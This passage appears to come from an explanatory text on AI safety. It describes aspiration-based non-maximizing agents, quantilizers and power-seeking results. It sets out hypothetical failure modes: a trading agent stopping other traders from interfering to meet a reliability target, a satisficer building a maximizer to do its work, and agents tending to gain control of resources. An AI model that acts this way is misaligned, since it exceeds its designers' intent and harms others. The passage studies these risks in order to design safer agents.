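Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, remove maximization from the goal. Designers specify an *aspiration set* of acceptable expected totals for the several measurements their agent tracks. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each, with no preference for more fruit or a lower price.

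The agent needs a correct model of its environment, which must have finitely many states and never let the agent return to a state it has left. Before acting, the agent works out which expected totals are achievable. At each step, it chooses an action freely. If that action would take the expected total out of the aspiration set, the agent mixes it with others that bring the total back. It then sets a suitable aspiration for the next state. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total always falls within the aspiration set if the original aspiration was achievable.

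Suppose profit is the only measurement and the trading agent's aspiration is an expected profit of exactly 5. If the agent freely picks C, which earns 6, it can meet the aspiration by choosing C 75% of the time and A, which earns 2, the rest of the time. Its mean true utility is then 5. If it freely picks B instead, it can also meet the aspiration exactly by mixing in X one time in 16, but its mean true utility is then -2.5.

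The guarantee therefore covers only what the agent measures. Protection against a wrong measurement has to come from how the agent chooses among the actions that still meet the guarantee. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for this choice. One is KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned from humans. Another is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. An agent that avoids states with a high disordering potential might turn down plan X even if its objective has no term for a crash, provided its model represents what happens to a market after such a move. They advise against fully maximizing or minimizing any of these criteria, since that would bring back the problem of optimizing a possibly misspecified objective.

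A modest goal can still lead to harm if the agent must be very sure of achieving it. Dima and colleagues let designers require a minimum probability for a desired event. Suppose the trading agent must have a 99.9% chance of earning at least 4, but ordinary plans fail 1% of the time because other traders interfere. The only plans reliable enough may be ones that stop the other traders from interfering. The designers could also limit the probability that the agent does this, but only if they foresee it.

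A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do its work, since a maximizer would easily reach the threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids this if delegating to a maximizer is very unusual in its reference behaviour. It might not be unusual if that behaviour comes from traders, who may use optimization software every day. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents.

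The choice of reference behaviour also affects whether a quantilizer tends to acquire power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform reference distribution among the agents it analyses. If nine out of ten possible outcomes require the agent to gain control of resources first, choosing uniformly among outcomes leads it to gain control 90% of the time, even without any optimization. Picking at random among good enough plans is likewise safe only when most of those plans are safe. Human behaviour is far from uniform, so a quantilizer based on it need not tend to gain control in this way.
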